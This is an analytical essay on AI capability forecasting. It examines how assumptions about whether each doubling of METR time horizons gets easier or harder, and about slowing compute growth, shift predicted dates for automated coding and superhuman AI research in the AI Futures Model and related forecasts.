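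The 10% rule can also be checked against earlier models, because a rule fitted to 2025 should hold for at least a few years before it. GPT-3.5 had an 80% horizon of about ten seconds, 6.5 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Those doublings would have taken 44 months under the 10% rule, or 29 months at a constant 4.5 months each. They took 35 months, which would fit each doubling taking 4% or 5% less time than the one before. Two models are far too few to estimate α, but they show how easily the estimate could have been something other than 10%.

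titotal made the same point with curves. One fit of the 10% type, with α at 8.4% and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, matched METR's data about as well as a curve that bends upwards without a singularity. By 2030 the first had an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though titotal's alternative seemed less plausible to them.

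The rule makes the step from one month to two about 40% easier than the step from one day to two, not "60% easier" as titotal wrote in the critique. A month is about five doublings longer than a day, and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, so the later step is about 60% as hard. (With a working month of 167 hours and a working day of eight, it is 63% as hard.)

The 10% reduction per doubling is also slightly smaller than the forecasters' intuition implies. Their intuition was that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week, which would need a reduction of about 13% per doubling. With a 10% reduction, the second stretch takes 60% as much progress as the first.

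Lifland's May 2025 update changed when the rule takes effect. It gave about a 25% chance to superexponential growth from the start and 10% to subexponential growth. In the remaining cases, growth was exponential at first and the 10% rule began at some longer horizon. titotal found this bizarre, but Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the argument for easier doublings is much stronger at long horizons. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, the ten-year horizon arrives after 65 months. That is much closer to the exponential forecast of 73 months than to the original 37.

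### From calendar time to effective compute

In a rule about calendar time, α combines any flattening of D with any acceleration in ability. AI 2027 added a further speed-up from AI doing research, so even its "exponential" case was superexponential in calendar time. titotal ran that part of the model backwards and found it implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic, by contrast, estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

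The AI Futures Model, which the same group published in December 2025, separates the shape of D from the growth of ability. Its horizon depends on effective compute, whose growth the model simulates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and its authors' replies to readers, the forecast proceeds in these steps:

1. Simulate progress with human researchers only, to convert the trend of horizons over time into a trend of horizons over effective compute.
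2. Extend that trend to the 80% horizon that an "Automated Coder" would need. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
3. Read off the effective compute at that point, and assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% there.
4. Run time forward, letting the automated coding speed up research and so the growth of effective compute.

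The shape of D enters at the second step, through the doubling difficulty growth factor. Call it g. If the next doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by d orders of magnitude, the one after requires g × d, and n doublings require

d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

This is the sum from the 10% rule, with g in place of 1 − α and orders of magnitude in place of months. At g = 1 the sum is n × d, and horizons grow exponentially in the logarithm of effective compute. If g is below 1, the total is bounded however large n gets. Each doubling takes more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last when g is above 1.

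Lifland's and Kokotajlo's central estimates of g are below 1, mainly because they expect AI to eventually outperform people at every task length, but their range includes values above 1. Lifland wrote that he set g somewhat higher than he otherwise would have because long training tasks are hard to create.

The table shows how much effective compute must grow to get from a one-hour 80% horizon, roughly that of Opus 4.6, to each of three horizons required for an Automated Coder. The unit is the growth needed for the next doubling of the horizon. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 125 years. Kokotajlo's was three years at first and later one year.

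| g | One year of work | Three years of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 1.00 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 28.0 |

At g = 0.9, reaching a 125-year horizon takes only about a quarter more growth than reaching a one-year horizon. It takes nearly two-thirds more at g = 1 and about twice as much at g = 1.05. A low g therefore makes a forecast less sensitive to the horizon the forecaster requires, which is little more than a guess.

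### How much the factor moves the date

The dates spread out more than the table suggests, because the authors expect the growth of inputs to slow. In Thomas Kwa's approximation of their compute path, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. On a log scale, the final rate is less than a quarter of the first. Doublings in the 2040s and 2050s therefore take several times as long as they would now.

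This helps explain why g alone moves the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, as Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One user who set g to 1 and kept the other default settings got 2042. Kokotajlo, with his lower horizon requirement, found that a pure exponential delayed his date from 2029 to 2034. The exponential version gave 2030 with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, so the present doubling time mattered nearly as much to his forecast as the shape of D.

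The same choice had mattered less in AI 2027's time-horizon model. With median parameters, that model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and 20 months later, in September 2028, under exponential growth. It assumed that AI would greatly speed up research, which shortened the later doublings in both cases. The AI Futures Model put the same milestone in December 2031. It attributes about two years of the delay from January 2027 to smaller research speed-ups before full automation, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, to counting the compute that experiments need, and to updated parameters.

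The factor g also seemed to affect progress after coding is automated. Kwa noticed that the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years at g = 0.9 to over four years at g = 1. One of the model's developers said this was mostly because the Automated Coder arrives later, when compute is growing more slowly. Setting g to 0.99 gave an Automated Coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave almost the same dates, December 2039 and February 2044.

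A commenter on the model objected that the arguments for a g below 1 concern the relationship between ability and horizons, and don't imply that ability will rise faster or that automating a company's coding takes less ability. Suppose a forecaster expects full automation at the ability level where, on an exponential trend, the horizon would be three years. If D turns out to be flatter, AI will reach a three-year horizon at a lower level of ability. The forecaster could conclude that automation will come sooner, or that a three-year horizon isn't enough for full automation.

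Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can automate coding. This is persuasive for horizons measured on realistic work, but less so for those measured on tidy benchmark tasks. Kokotajlo partly accepted the objection. He doubted that he should keep his horizon requirement fixed when switching to an exponential trend, because the switch changes how he would interpret a given horizon. The 2028-to-2049 range varies g but holds the requirement constant, so it probably overstates how much D affects the date of automation.

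Kwa responded by leaving time horizons out of his forecast. His simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33 and tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. The model assumes that the logit of that share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa excluded superexponential growth to be conservative. But his model replaces an assumption about the shape of horizon growth with one about the slope of the line relating automation to compute, which nobody has measured well. In Kwa's range, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

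### What the 2026 revisions changed

The forecasts changed a good deal during 2026, but the forecasters did not give g as the reason for any of the main changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his horizon requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

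In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the dispute over superexponential horizons one of the method's "huge weaknesses" because it leads to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 for an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. Uplift minus one would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

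The authors expect uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but say this matters much less than it does for horizons. The arithmetic supports this. If each of those doublings took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. The same rule takes years off a horizon forecast because it applies to many more doublings. The main problem with uplift is that it rests partly on employees' estimates of their own productivity, but being wrong about curvature has little effect on a forecast that uses it. All three methods gave similar dates.

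The November revision changed the research speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They left the distributions for all parameters, including g, unchanged and kept only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate.

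The filtered model's median for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers obsolete, was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it ruled out many of the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest. Filtering can shift g indirectly, because runs with a low g need less effective compute for an Automated Coder. Those runs tend to have more automation by late 2026, so they may be over-represented among the runs that pass the filter. A shift towards low g would not be new evidence that D flattens, since a run can also match the speed-up for other reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error, including different parameters and a different structure, and reached no strong conclusion.

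The AI 2027 scenario had been too fast on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A forecast can therefore err in opposite directions on benchmarks and research speed-up, and neither comparison isolates the shape of D.

### When compute slows

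Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also put compute on the input axis, but they assume that horizons grow as a fixed power of effective compute. That corresponds to g = 1. They treat experimental compute as the main constraint on better algorithms, so companies that buy compute more slowly also improve their algorithms more slowly. Once algorithmic progress has settled into step with compute, the relationship is

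growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + s) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon, and s is the algorithmic progress that comes with each 1% growth in experimental compute. The paper's figures of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for s give a multiplier of about 0.9. Whatever the multiplier's value, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

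The authors applied this assumption to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown.

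The researchers derive the fixed power from the observation that compute and horizons both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Horizons have since accelerated without a matching acceleration in compute, which weakens that premise. But the researchers also test the fixed power more directly, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of open models. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the amount of training differs. They estimated most of these models' horizons from other benchmarks and plotted them against compute. A single slope for all 30 points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

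The remaining curvature was evidence against the claim that doublings get easier. The horizon rose slightly less with each successive tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a g above 1. Allowing for this increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The data cover only two families of fairly weak models, so they are of little use for predicting performance on tasks that take weeks. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of how horizons respond to compute when algorithms stay the same, and it does not support a low g.

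The paper's most vulnerable assumption is that neither human nor AI labour limits algorithmic progress. This rules out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development without extra compute. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep rising, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Large amounts of AI labour would matter more, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening.

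A slowdown in compute can also delay or prevent the infinite horizon that a bounded D implies. Suppose the next doubling takes four months at today's rate of input growth and g is 0.9. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months at that rate. If input growth halves after two years, the remaining 16 months' worth of growth takes 32 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead. If inputs stop growing before ability reaches the ceiling on difficulty, the horizon stays finite.

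Effective compute is an imperfect input axis because nobody observes it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. A reader of the AI Futures Model argued for using calendar time instead, noting that Moore's law makes a straighter line against years than against cumulative investment in chips. Another reader cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The choice of axis matters little for short forecasts, since inputs have grown steadily, but it becomes important once a forecast extends past an expected slowdown in input growth.

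### A procedure for forecasters

The following steps keep the assumption about D visible:

1. Choose the input axis. Use calendar time for a few doublings, and effective compute if the growth of inputs is likely to change.
2. State the shape of D as the difficulty of each doubling relative to the previous one, and give the horizon at which any bend starts.
3. Vary the curvature in both directions, including values at which doublings get harder.
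4. Report the effects of D, of input growth and of AI's own research separately before combining them.

As an example, the table below starts from the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. It shows how many months it would take to reach two longer horizons if input growth stays steady or is halved after the first year.

| g | One year of work, steady inputs | One year of work, halved growth | Ten years of work, steady inputs | Ten years of work, halved growth |
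|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17 | 23 | 23 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 44 |
| 1.00 | 22 | 33 | 34 | 57 |
| 1.05 | 25 | 39 | 43 | 73 |

If inputs keep growing steadily, the choice of g shifts the date when AI reaches a one-year time horizon by eight months, and the date for a ten-year horizon by 20 months. If input growth halves, the range of dates for the ten-year horizon doubles to about 40 months.

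The fourth step matters because different assumptions can produce the same dates. Suppose D is straight, but AI's contribution to research doubles the growth of inputs after the first year. AI then reaches the two horizons after 17 and 23 months, the same as in the first row with steady inputs.
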